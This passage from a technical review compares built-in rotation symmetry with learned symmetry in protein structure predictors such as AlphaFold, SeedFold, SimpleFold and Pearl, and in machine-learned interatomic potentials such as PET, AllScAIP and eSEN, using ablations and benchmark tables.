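Labels have always been scarce in protein structure prediction, because determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a training set of 180,540 experimental structures, all released by September 2021, from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such results. AlphaFold 3 left out rotation symmetry and was more accurate than its predecessor, even though a symmetry prior is usually expected to be especially valuable when labels are scarce.

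The task is to predict the position of every atom in a protein from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. A sequence has no orientation, so rotation symmetry does not apply to a network that takes in only sequences. Rotation symmetry matters when a network takes in atom positions and improves them, which in both versions of AlphaFold happens mainly in the last stage. Before that, a network called the trunk compares the sequence with those of related proteins and fills in a table with one entry for every pair of residues. The entries hold information that rotation does not change, such as the distance between two residues.

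### Residue frames and invariant point attention

AlphaFold 2's last stage, the structure module, treats a protein as a set of rigid triangles, one for each residue. The corners of each triangle are three backbone atoms. Each triangle has a frame, made up of a rotation R and a position t. All the triangles start at the origin in the same orientation, and the module moves them into place over several rounds. Neighbouring residues may separate along the way, which lets the module adjust all parts of the chain at once.

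In each round, a step called invariant point attention sets how strongly each residue's update depends on every other residue. For every residue, the network generates points in the residue's own coordinate system and converts each point p to shared coordinates as Rp + t. Residues whose points lie closer together get larger attention weights. The network then takes a weighted average of a second set of points and converts the result back to each residue's own coordinates.

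For example, suppose residue 1 sits at the origin, unrotated, and residue 2 sits at (4, 0, 0), turned by 90 degrees about the z axis. If each has a point at (1, 0, 0) in its own coordinates, the two points are at (1, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 0) in shared coordinates, and their squared distance is 10. Rotating the whole protein by 90 degrees about the z axis moves the points to (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 4, 0), but their squared distance is still 10. In residue 1's own coordinates, residue 2's point is at (4, 1, 0) both times. The network therefore computes the same numbers in every orientation. It outputs a small rotation and shift for each residue in that residue's own coordinates, so the new positions rotate with the protein whatever the parameter values.

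The training loss ignores orientation too. The program lines up one predicted frame with the corresponding true frame, measures how far all the atoms are from their true positions, and repeats this for every frame. Because the alignment removes any difference in overall orientation, AlphaFold 2 doesn't need rotated copies in training. A mirror-image prediction still gets a high loss, because rotation can't turn a protein into its mirror image.

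In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, part of a blind test of structure prediction held every two years. Jumper and colleagues report that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

### Removing the symmetric module

Jumper and colleagues retrained the network without individual components to find out which ones mattered. They measured the change in accuracy on 87 protein domains from CASP14 and on 2,261 other protein chains that had few close relatives among known structures. Replacing invariant point attention with a simple projection of the trunk's output reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more when they also removed recycling, which feeds the network's output back in as input for three more passes.

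A plausible explanation is that the two components overlap, since both refine a draft structure. With recycling in place, the trunk can correct much of what a cruder last stage gets wrong. In another experiment that supports this, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate structure module on the output of each of the trunk's 48 blocks. The first few blocks were enough to find the final structure of one CASP14 protein, while a difficult protein from the SARS-CoV-2 virus needed nearly all of them. In both cases the trunk, which has no coordinates to rotate, largely determined the fold.

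However, the ablation left a symmetry prior in the loss, which did not depend on the protein's overall orientation. The network without invariant point attention therefore never had to match a particular orientation. The result is evidence that AlphaFold 2 could work without equivariant refinement, but not that it could work without any built-in help with rotations.

### AlphaFold 3's diffusion module

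AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes that can include DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. Abramson and colleagues replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion module that works directly on atom coordinates. They did this partly because removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect on AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and partly to handle more kinds of molecules. Frames and side-chain angles suit amino acids, but a drug molecule has no standard backbone triangle to attach a frame to.

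Diffusion also removes the need for the carefully tuned penalties that the old module used to keep bond lengths and angles plausible. A network that must give one answer under uncertainty tends to average the possibilities, and the average of two good structures can have impossible bonds. A diffusion model samples one possibility at a time, so its bonds stay well defined even where the overall position is uncertain. It learns local chemistry from training at low noise levels and the overall shape from training at high noise levels.

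The diffusion module has no built-in symmetry, so it has to learn from rotated copies. This takes relatively little compute because the compute-intensive trunk runs only once per training example. The program makes 48 noisy copies of the true structure and randomly rotates and shifts each one. With 256 examples in a batch, one training step covers 12,288 noisy structures. By contrast, when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained an interatomic potential on rotated copies, the whole network had to process each copy. Learned symmetry can also be quite accurate in models of this kind. In Proteína, equivariance error was at most a few per cent of the loss late in training.

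Abramson and colleagues report that 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions on PoseBusters, a benchmark of proteins with small molecules bound to them, had the wrong chirality, meaning that some group of atoms was the mirror image of the correct one. These errors occurred even though the network received reference structures with the correct handedness and the ranking of its predictions penalized mistakes. They are weak evidence that the model needed built-in rotation symmetry, because a network can respect rotations perfectly and still produce the wrong mirror image. For proteins, AlphaFold 2 got its handedness mainly from its frame-based loss, which AlphaFold 3 dropped along with the frames.

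The change to diffusion also made AlphaFold 3 prone to generating plausible but false structure in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts such regions as long loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

### Triangle operations

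AlphaFold 3 kept another kind of prior almost unchanged. Its trunk still has 48 blocks that update the table of residue pairs using operations on triangles of residues. If residues i and k are 5 ångströms apart and k and j are 4 ångströms apart, then i and j are at most 9 ångströms apart. A table that breaks such rules does not describe any arrangement of points in space.

Triangle multiplication updates the entry for residues i and j by going through every third residue k:

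new z_ij = z_ij + Σ_k a(z_ik) · b(z_jk),

where z_ij is the list of numbers stored for the pair, a and b are learned linear maps, and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number. (The full version also has learned gates.) Triangle attention covers the same triangles but uses attention weights to select the residues k that count. In both, the work grows as the cube of the number of residues, so doubling a protein's length multiplies it by eight.

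The triangle operations involve no rotations, because the entries in the table don't change when the protein is rotated. They build in the geometry of distances rather than a symmetry. So whether AlphaFold's successors need rotation symmetry in the last stage is a separate question from whether they need triangle operations in the trunk.

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of the second question in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*. They trained Boltz-1, an open model built like AlphaFold 3, with three different trunks. The first was the standard Pairformer. The second, Pairmixer, kept triangle multiplication but dropped triangle attention. The third was an ordinary transformer that updates only a list of residues, not the table of pairs. All three used the same kind of diffusion module, without built-in rotation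 symmetry. The table gives their scores on about 540 test structures, with training time in GPU-days in brackets. The score, lDDT, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms.

| Model size | Sequence-only transformer | Pairformer | Pairmixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.68 (86) | 0.74 (125) | 0.73 (98) |
| Medium | 0.67 (128) | 0.75 (194) | 0.76 (146) |
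| Large | 0.69 (173) | 0.76 (290) | 0.75 (192) |
| Large, after fine-tuning | 0.70 (232) | 0.78 (421) | 0.78 (269) |

The transformer barely improved with size, and the small Pairformer beat the largest transformer with about half the training compute. The gap was wider for antibodies bound to their targets, where the large Pairformer and Pairmixer each succeeded on 23% of 70 complexes and the transformer on 8%. The transformer scored slightly higher than the Pairformer on RNA, 0.61 against 0.58, but that test had only 27 structures. Within this range of compute, the pair table and its triangle operations helped far more than extra training, although none of the three models had built-in rotation symmetry.

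### Cheaper triangles

Pairmixer matched the Pairformer with about a third less training time, and for inputs of 2,048 tokens (residues or single atoms) it cut prediction time from about 1,000 seconds to 250. But both kinds of triangle operation helped in a small model with a short training schedule, where removing either one lowered lDDT from 0.74 to 0.70, and Pairmixer caught up only with more training.

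Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, went further with TriHyena, an operation whose work grows only slightly faster than the square of the length. Where triangle multiplication sums over all third residues, TriHyena combines the two entries for residues i and k, in both directions, and spreads the result along the sequence with a learned filter. It trained up to seven times as fast as an optimised version of triangle attention. To test its accuracy, Moradzadeh and colleagues trained reduced versions of RosettaFold-3, another model in the AlphaFold 3 style:

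| Trunk | Proteins (lDDT) | Protein–protein interfaces | Protein–ligand interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle multiplication and attention | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena instead of attention | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena instead of both | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

Replacing attention caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but replacing both attention and triangle multiplication worsened predictions of the interfaces between molecules. One possible cause is the loss of a symmetry, in this case to the order of the molecules rather than to rotation. The order in which a user lists the molecules of a complex is arbitrary, and triangle multiplication ignores it. TriHyena's filter depends on how far apart two residues are in the input list, which is meaningful within a chain, but TriHyena may give different answers when the molecules are reordered. Moradzadeh and colleagues raise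 this explanation but cannot separate it from the effect of training on fragments of 256 tokens and testing on complexes of up to 1,100.

Most recent models have kept triangle mixing and enlarged the table of pair features. AlphaFold 2 and 3 stored 128 numbers for each pair. Moradzadeh and colleagues list 2026 models that store 256 (Protenix-v2) and 384 (RFD4-Proteina, a design model from November). They also cite models that removed triangle mixing entirely, including one from 2026 built on a protein language model.

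### Folding without pairs or triangles

The best-known attempt to remove both priors is Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model built from ordinary transformer blocks without a pair table, triangle updates, an alignment of related sequences or equivariant layers. Like Proteína, it uses flow matching, and it learns rotation symmetry from randomly rotated training structures. It comes in sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters.

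SimpleFold takes its input from ESM2-3B, a language model that other researchers had already trained on protein sequences, rather than from the bare sequence. Wang and colleagues kept that model's parameters fixed. The closest comparison is with ESMFold, which also uses a protein language model instead of an alignment but keeps the pair table, the triangles and an equivariant last stage. The table gives mean TM-scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how well the overall predicted shape matches the real one, on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 benchmark and 70 from CASP14.

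| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 700 million | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | 0.835 | 0.712 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |

The largest SimpleFold scored slightly higher than ESMFold on the harder benchmark and slightly lower on the easier one, but it scored well below AlphaFold 2 on CASP14. A thirtyfold increase in parameters, with about four times as much training data for the largest model, closed just under half of the gap. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from missing information about related proteins rather than from the architecture. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases from AlphaFold 2's search, its average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points out of 100.

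SimpleFold improved as it grew, while the sequence-only transformer in Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' experiment hardly did. SimpleFold used a pretrained language model and a far larger training set, and either could explain the difference. So a plain transformer can partly make up for missing triangle operations, but the only evidence for this comes from a model trained on much more data.

### Predicted structures as training data

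Nearly all of that extra data came from other structure predictors. SimpleFold's training set has about 160,000 experimental structures, but the smaller models also trained on roughly 2 million predicted ones and the largest on almost 9 million. When Wang and colleagues trained the 700-million-parameter version on progressively larger mixtures, its accuracy tended to rise with the number of distinct structures.

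Training on predicted structures goes back to AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimental structures and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences without known ones. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. The program cropped the proteins and removed some related sequences from the alignments, so the new network had to reach the same structures from less information. This self-distillation considerably improved accuracy, even though AlphaFold 2 had built-in rotation symmetry. Unconstrained models are therefore not the only ones that benefit from large amounts of predicted data.

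Zhou and colleagues, at ByteDance, argue that AlphaFold 3's last stage is a general-purpose transformer without AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry, and that such networks generalize poorly from small datasets. They therefore expanded the training set to 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental structures in it. Of the predicted structures, 3.3 million came from the public AlphaFold database, and they predicted another 23.1 million with AlphaFold 2's parameters. Half of the training examples still came from the experimental set, so the network trained on the average experimental structure about 146 times as often as on the average predicted one.

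To test whether the predicted structures mattered, Zhou and colleagues continued training a partly trained model without them. Its accuracy on single proteins dropped immediately. The experiment did not include an equivariant last stage, so it can't show whether built-in symmetry would have reduced the need for predicted structures.

Training on predicted structures also complicates any claim that a model has done without priors. AlphaFold 2, which has an equivariant structure module and triangle updates, generated most of the predicted structures that SeedFold trained on. SimpleFold's came from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. A plain transformer trained on these structures learns from the output of models with built-in priors, so in effect it gets that knowledge from the labels instead of the architecture. It can also inherit the earlier models' mistakes.

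SeedFold enlarged the trunk rather than the diffusion module. Widening the pair table from 128 to 512 numbers per pair raised the parameter count from 432 million to 923 million and improved accuracy more than making the network deeper. Doubling the depth of the diffusion module helped least. Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that the module translates a nearly complete answer into coordinates. If they are right, little accuracy can be gained or lost in the diffusion module, which is the stage where rotation symmetry matters.

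A second version, SeedFold-Linear, has a table 384 wide and a form of triangle attention that uses less compute. The figures below compare the two versions with earlier models on FoldBench, a benchmark of 1,522 structures, by the percentage of interfaces each model predicted acceptably.

| Model | Protein–protein | Antibody–antigen | Protein–ligand | Protein–DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | 68.5 | 23.6 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
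| Boltz-1 | 68.3 | 33.5 | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| Protenix-0.5 | 71.5 | 41.0 | 62.3 | 71.4 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 72.9 | 47.9 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| SeedFold | 74.0 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 72.6 |
| SeedFold-Linear | 74.1 | 46.9 | 66.5 | 76.0 |

SeedFold is ahead of AlphaFold 3 on antibodies and slightly ahead on pairs of proteins, but AlphaFold 3 keeps a clear lead on DNA.

### Pearl

Pearl, a model from the drug discovery company Genesis Molecular AI that predicts how small molecules bind to proteins, returns to built-in rotation symmetry. Its diffusion module is made of equivariant transformer blocks, which Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) call unique among models of this type. They still train it on randomly rotated structures. The trunk relies on triangle multiplication, so Pearl has both kinds of prior.

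Dobles and colleagues count a prediction as a success if the small molecule lies within 2 ångströms of its true position and the structure passes a set of physical checks. Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of 702 structures from the Runs N' Poses benchmark, and AlphaFold 3 on 74.4%. On 111 unpublished structures from the company's drug programmes, Pearl's success rate was 62.0%, against 36.6% for Boltz-1x, the best comparable open model. Pearl's lead grew under a stricter limit of 1 ångström, where the success rates were 36.0% and 9.3%.

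These figures use the best of each model's five predictions, which a chemist could identify only with a reliable way to rank them. Pearl's lead on Runs N' Poses is much smaller when each model is scored on a single random prediction. Pearl came within 2 ångströms on 79.0% of structures and AlphaFold 3 on 77.6%, a difference about the size of the statistical error. When predictions also had to pass the physical checks, Boltz-1x was slightly ahead of Pearl, at 69.9% against 67.9%. At 1 ångström with the checks, Pearl was still first, at 55.0% against 48.8% for AlphaFold 3.

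Pearl also differs from its rivals in more than symmetry. Dobles and colleagues trained it in five stages of increasing difficulty, gave it a more flexible way to use known structures as templates, and added a large set of synthetic complexes, made by placing virtual molecules in known proteins with physics-based methods. When they trained a smaller version of Pearl on increasing shares of 582,065 synthetic structures covering 910 proteins, its success rate rose at every step. For the equivariant module, they offer only a hypothesis that it contributes to generalization by making better use of each example. This is reasonable in a field with so few experimental structures, but Pearl's benchmark scores cannot confirm it.

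Pearl shows that a model with an equivariant last stage can be among the best at predicting how drug-like molecules bind. Abramson and colleagues reasonably found AlphaFold 2's frames awkward for such molecules, but equivariant layers that work on individual atoms don't need frames.

### How much of the progress came from dropping symmetry

Dropping rotation symmetry explains very little of the gain in accuracy since AlphaFold 2. The most direct evidence is still AlphaFold 2's own ablation, in which removing the equivariant attention made the model slightly worse. Abramson and colleagues left the symmetry out of AlphaFold 3 as unnecessary rather than harmful, and gained a design that treats every kind of molecule alike. That design probably made AlphaFold 3 easier to build and extend, but it does not by itself explain why the predictions improved.

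The FoldBench scores support the same conclusion. All six models compared generate atom positions with diffusion modules that lack built-in rotation symmetry, yet their success rates on antibodies range from 24% to 53%. Choices other than symmetry must account for that spread. SeedFold, for instance, has a pair table four times as wide as Boltz-1's and was trained on far more structures.

Some of the improvement is due to more sampling at prediction time rather than to the trained network. AlphaFold 3's reported success on antibodies comes from running the model with 1,000 random seeds per complex and keeping the prediction it ranked highest. Accuracy on antibodies was still rising at 1,000 seeds, while most other kinds of complex gained little beyond the usual five.

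## Molecules and materials

Few developers of structure predictors have trained the same model with and without built-in rotation symmetry. Interatomic potentials allow a closer comparison, because equivariant and unconstrained models are trained on the same public datasets and tested on the same benchmarks. In February 2026 the unconstrained model PET held first place in the main ranking for materials, but by November an equivariant model led and PET was eighth.

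### The two lines of models

The line of equivariant models began with NequIP and MACE. Meta's eSEN later became the base for UMA, a family of models trained on at least 459 million structures of molecules, materials and catalysts. The 2026 NequIP and Allegro models of Kavanagh and colleagues are also equivariant. Allegro passes no messages between atoms, so each atom's energy depends only on its close surroundings. This makes it easy to divide a very large simulation among many GPUs.

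The unconstrained models include Orb (Orbital Materials), PET (EPFL), and EScAIP, which researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley developed into AllScAIP. All of them rely on training to learn rotation symmetry.

Models in both lines also differ in how they compute forces. A conservative model computes them as the slope of its predicted energy, so a simulation that uses them conserves energy. A direct-force model predicts forces as a separate output, which is two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee that they match the slope of any energy. Developers often train with direct forces first and switch to conservative ones for the last few passes through the training data.

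### Two large datasets and their cost

In 2023 the first general-purpose MACE model for materials was trained on 1.58 million structures. Meta has since led the creation of two datasets that are each more than sixty times as large. OMat24 covers inorganic materials, many of them far from their stable shapes, and its training set has 100.6 million structures according to the model page *DPA4-OMat24*. OMol25, which Meta produced with Berkeley Lab and other partners, has more than 100 million DFT calculations on biomolecules, electrolytes, metal complexes and smaller organic molecules.

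Generating DFT labels takes far more computing than training models does. The news item *Meta releases chemistry research data set and model* reports that OMol25 took 6 billion compute hours, or about 60 hours per calculation. Kavanagh and colleagues needed at most 750 GPU-hours to train a potential on a materials dataset of similar size. Even if one GPU-hour were worth a thousand of the hours spent on DFT, the labels would have taken thousands of times as much computing as the training.

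Because the labels are public, developers don't have to generate them and can use their compute for larger models or more passes through the same data. Both help an unconstrained network learn the symmetry.

### What AllScAIP gains from geometric features

*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed test of priors at this scale. In each block of its model, AllScAIP, the neighbours of each atom first attend to one another, and then every atom attends to every other atom in the structure. The second step lets distant charges affect each other, but its computation grows with the square of the number of atoms.

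Qu and colleagues could add two geometric encodings to the attention scores. The angular encoding evaluates spherical harmonics in the direction of each neighbour and multiplies them into the score between two neighbours. For each order l, the products sum to a polynomial in cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The polynomial is cos θ for l = 1 and (3 cos² θ − 1)/2 for l = 2, which gives the network information about angles directly. The distance encoding adds a learned mixture of sin(ωr)/(ωr) terms to the score between any two atoms, where r is their distance and ω takes 32 values.

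They trained the network with and without both encodings, at two sizes, on 4 million and on 102 million structures from OMol25. All runs in the table include all-to-all attention. Energy errors are for whole structures because a software fault distorted the per-atom figures.

| Parameters | Training structures | Force error with encodings (meV/Å) | Force error without | Energy error with encodings (meV) | Energy error without |
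|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 | 10.21 | 85.2 | 102.9 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 | 7.22 | 48.6 | 57.9 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 | 7.55 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 | 5.23 | 37.3 | 36.1 |

For the larger network, removing the encodings raised the force error by 10% with 4 million structures but by only 2.5% with 102 million, where the energy error fell slightly. Qu and colleagues conclude that a network can learn angles and distances from enough data. For the smaller network, however, removing the encodings raised the force error by 9% at both dataset sizes and the energy error by about 20%. So the encodings could be removed with little loss of accuracy only when both the network and the dataset were large, perhaps because a small network has too little capacity to learn geometry along with everything else.

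The encodings also slow the model down. Without them, the 85-million-parameter network ran 3.6 times as fast on a system of 1,000 atoms, so even a 10% higher error might be acceptable in some uses.

All-to-all attention remained useful at every scale. In the larger network without encodings, adding it lowered the force error by 11% with 4 million structures and by 15% with 102 million. For biomolecules, the largest structures in OMol25, it lowered the energy error from 90.4 to 48.3 meV with the smaller dataset and from 63.9 to 22.4 meV with the larger one.

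Both versions of AllScAIP have to learn rotation symmetry, so this experiment doesn't compare an equivariant model with an unconstrained one. The encodings are extra inputs that the network can use or ignore. The runs on 4 million structures made 80 passes through the data and those on 102 million made 10, so the runs on the larger dataset processed about three times as many structures in total. Either the variety of the data or the longer training could explain the change.

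The small differences may also be partly due to chance. With 102 million structures, removing only the angular encoding gave a force error of 5.51, which is worse than removing both encodings (5.23). Either the two encodings interact unexpectedly or separate training runs differ by several per cent.

Qu and colleagues suspect that even the neighbour list is a prior that large models can do without. They cite *Transformers discover molecular structure without graph priors* (Kreiman and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with AllScAIP. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain transformer also had no neighbour list, but its error stopped improving early in training, so whether a transformer works without one seems to depend on the training recipe.

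### AllScAIP against eSEN at two dataset sizes

Qu and colleagues also list results for eSEN on the same validation data, so the two lines can be compared. The figures below are for the medium-sized eSEN and the 85-million-parameter AllScAIP with encodings. Both models predict forces directly. Neutral organics are the molecules in OMol25 most like those Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used.

| | eSEN, 4 million | AllScAIP, 4 million | eSEN, 102 million | AllScAIP, 102 million |
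|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force error, all structures (meV/Å) | 6.78 | 6.88 | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Energy error, all structures (meV) | 76.6 | 59.7 | 49.2 | 37.3 |
| Force error, neutral organics (meV/Å) | 9.26 | 8.93 | 5.62 | 6.03 |
| Energy error, neutral organics (meV) | 33.3 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

Across all structures, AllScAIP's energy error was 22% lower than eSEN's with the small dataset and 24% lower with the large one. Most of this lead comes from large and highly charged structures, where all-to-all attention has an advantage over eSEN's short cutoff.

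Long-range effects matter less for neutral organics, and there the equivariant model, eSEN, overtook AllScAIP as data grew. AllScAIP had slightly lower force and energy errors with 4 million structures, but with 102 million, eSEN's force error was 7% lower and its energy error 16% lower. This gap is in the same direction as the one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, but far smaller than their roughly eightfold gap at 1,000 PFLOPs. The comparison covers only two dataset sizes, and the two models may not have had equal training compute.

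### PET on molecules and materials

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* reports that built-in symmetry helped less in larger models. The comparison used SPICE, a collection of DFT calculations on drug-like molecules and peptides. PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, was tested against eSEN, which does. A PET model with 14 million parameters had a higher force error than a small eSEN on six of the seven groups of test molecules. A PET model with 190 million parameters had a lower force error than the large eSEN on every group except water and amino acids in water, and a lower energy error on all seven.

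The large PET made 300 passes through the data, three times as many as eSEN. Each pass took less computation, and judging by how fast the trained models run, the two probably needed about the same training compute. PET offered a good trade-off between accuracy and speed at every system size tested, although according to the study, better software could shift the balance either way.

For materials, the group trained a PET model with 730 million parameters, about 24 times as many as eSEN's materials model. The extra parameters add almost no running time, because most of PET's parameters process atoms, and a structure typically has 30 to 50 times fewer atoms than pairs of neighbours.

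After training on OMat24, PET needed 30 to 100 passes to fit a dataset a thousand times smaller, compared with 700 or more when trained from scratch. The pretrained model probably needed fewer passes because it had already learned rotation symmetry.

PET did less well on OMol25, where its largest version had a force error of 7.2 meV/Å after 15 passes through the training data, much higher than the errors of eSEN and AllScAIP. The group says it ran short of GPU time and expects longer training to help.

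### Targets beyond energies and forces

Abbott and colleagues tested PET on properties with more angular detail than energies and forces, and compared it with a released model for each.

For dipoles and polarizabilities, a PET model with 11 million parameters was faster and more accurate than an equivariant MACE model. However, the test conditions favoured PET on speed, because PET ran in single precision and MACE in double. MACE also ran without NVIDIA's optimised routines, which had made it more than five times faster in the gold experiment.

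The second target was magnetic shielding, which chemists use to interpret nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurements. One PET network matched or beat ShiftML4, an ensemble of eight networks, in less than half the running time. ShiftML4 is also based on PET, so this result does not compare models with and without built-in symmetry. When Abbott and colleagues retrained PET with ShiftML4's target scaling, its hydrogen error rose two- to threefold, so part of the gain for hydrogen came from that training choice.

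The electron density is the hardest of the three, and here PET was compared with an equivariant NequIP model. The networks predict coefficients that describe the density as a sum of standard functions centred on the atoms. With the same coefficients as targets, PET roughly matched NequIP only after further training on an error measure for the density itself, and NequIP still did better on unfamiliar molecules. Abbott and colleagues then switched to coefficients fitted by minimising the electrostatic energy of the leftover error. With these, PET beat NequIP on every measure and took about a third of the time per atom.

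Changes in training and a larger set of standard functions made PET's energy errors more than ten times smaller without changing the network's backbone. Few comparisons between equivariant and unconstrained potentials show a difference that large. Nobody has trained NequIP on the new coefficients used to train PET, so PET's lead may come as much from the targets as from the architecture.

### Current standings

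Matbench Discovery is the main public ranking for materials. Its combined score gives 50% weight to finding stable crystals, 40% to predicting how well crystals conduct heat, and 10% to reproducing their exact shapes. The table shows selected entries from the November 2026 ranking of 49 models.

| Rank | Model | Rotation symmetry | Parameters (millions) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max | Built in | 99 | 0.913 |
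| 6 | EquiformerV3 | Built in | 30 | 0.902 |
| 7 | GRACE-3L | Built in | 42 | 0.900 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | Learned | 730 | 0.898 |
| 9 | DPA-4.1-Air | Built in | 5 | 0.893 |
| 11 | eSEN-30M | Built in | 30 | 0.888 |
| 13 | NequIP-OAM-XL | Built in | 32 | 0.886 |
| 15 | MACE-SOYO | Built in | 6 | 0.873 |
| 19 | Orb v3 | Learned | 26 | 0.861 |

EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) reports that PET reached first place early in the year, ahead of Meta models that used far more computing power. All seven entries now above it appeared between April and October.

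The ranking does not include speed, although NequIP-OAM-XL runs simulations about ten times faster than eSEN-30M. DeepModeling (2026), the open-source group behind DPA, plotted accuracy against speed for its own models and ten others. Only DPA4 models were on the frontier, meaning that no other model was both faster and more accurate. PET's score also does not reflect the extra running time needed to average its predictions over a grid of rotations, which grows with the number of rotations.

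Meta's *FAIR Chemistry Leaderboard* ranks models on the molecular dataset OMol25. In its February 2026 version, GemNet-OC, which has built-in symmetry, had the lowest energy error among models trained on the full dataset, at 34.5 meV. AllScAIP, which learns symmetry, was close behind at 35.9 meV and had a lower force error than GemNet-OC, 4.66 meV/Å against 5.85. The better of two UMA models had an energy error of 59.4 meV and a force error of 5.44 meV/Å, while MACE had errors of 246.6 meV and 10.03 meV/Å.

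Qu and colleagues also ranked 17 models on seven chemical tests. The table gives the average rank and the errors in meV on three of them: the interaction energy between a protein and a small molecule, the energy differences between shapes of one molecule, and the energy of molecules as they move apart or together.

| Model | Rotation symmetry | Average rank | Protein–molecule interaction | Shapes of one molecule | Changing distance |
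|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllScAIP, medium | Learned | 3.43 | 29.5 | 4.99 | 10.1 |
| eSEN, medium | Built in | 4.14 | 64.2 | 3.57 | 109.8 |
| UMA, medium | Built in | 4.86 | 76.8 | 2.53 | 138.1 |
| GemNet-OC, 12 Å cutoff | Built in | 9.71 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 77.1 |
| MACE, large | Built in | 14.29 | 297.4 | 6.78 | 244.8 |

AllScAIP leads on average, but eSEN beat it on four of the seven tests. AllScAIP's lead comes mostly from tests in which distant atoms interact. On those tests, a model's range matters more than its symmetry. Shortening GemNet-OC's cutoff from 12 to 6 ångströms, for example, raised its error on protein–molecule interactions from 19.4 to 47.0 meV. Equivariant models can also improve at long range. An updated version of the small UMA cut its error on the distance test from 195 to 32 meV.

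### What the rankings mix together

A model's place in these rankings depends on data, compute and tuning as well as symmetry, and the effects of data are often larger than the gaps between the leaders. In Matbench Discovery, eSEN's score rose from 0.797 to 0.888 when its training set grew from 1.58 million to 113 million structures, while first-placed DPA leads PET by only 0.015. Nequix, a small equivariant model, gained 0.026 from extra training data on crystal vibrations, which bear directly on heat conduction. The leading DPA entry used the same kind of data, but DPA scored 0.910 without it, still ahead of PET.

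The benchmark may limit how much advantage a better architecture can show. Kavanagh and colleagues found that going from 10.5 million to 113 million structures hardly improved NequIP's predictions of crystal stability, although its predictions of heat conduction kept improving. The extra structures were mostly distorted versions of crystals already in the data, so they added no new chemistry.

NequIP's largest errors were for compounds of metals such as iron and manganese. The DFT labels include a correction for these metals in oxides and fluorides but not in other compounds, so a model has to fit inconsistent targets. Other potentials trained on the same data had similar errors, whatever their architecture.

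In the ranking, a penalty for predicting forces directly can also look like a penalty for missing symmetry. The medium-sized EquiformerV2 is equivariant but predicts forces directly, and it scores only 0.558. It identifies stable crystals slightly better than Orb v3, but its heat-conduction error is more than eight times as large. The PET group tested energy conservation and rotational symmetry on a single model. Averaging over rotations left the conservative model's heat-conduction error unchanged at 0.119. Switching to direct forces raised it to 0.197 with averaging and 0.216 without. On this test, energy conservation mattered much more than the small remaining errors in rotational symmetry.

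Compute is the hardest factor to separate, because the rankings don't report it. DeepModeling's *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery* reports that a DPA4 model trained for one day on a single consumer graphics card matched the accuracy of an eSEN model that took more than 300 GPU-days to train. Both models are equivariant, and if they can differ that much in efficiency, a modest gap between an equivariant and an unconstrained model is weak evidence about symmetry.

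Larger versions of UMA were more accurate on these benchmarks. From the small to the medium to the large version, the force error on OMat24 fell from 57.1 to 47.3 to 43.5 meV/Å, and the energy error on a catalyst benchmark nearly halved, from 63.6 meV for the small version to 32.6 meV for the large one. The medium version of AllScAIP had an energy error of 59.3 meV on the same catalyst benchmark, but UMA had more data and compute, and Qu and colleagues did little to tune AllScAIP for materials or catalysts.

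The controlled studies avoid most of these problems, but they test a narrower situation. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main experiments, every network made a single pass over the same molecules and had to fit in the memory of one GPU. Developers who compete in the rankings can make as many passes through a fixed public dataset as their compute allows. Extra passes did not close the gap when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated a small part of their data. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments on colliding objects, however, extra passes let the plain transformer, with data augmentation, catch up with GATr on small datasets. The success of PET and AllScAIP is therefore compatible with a real advantage for equivariant models at equal compute.

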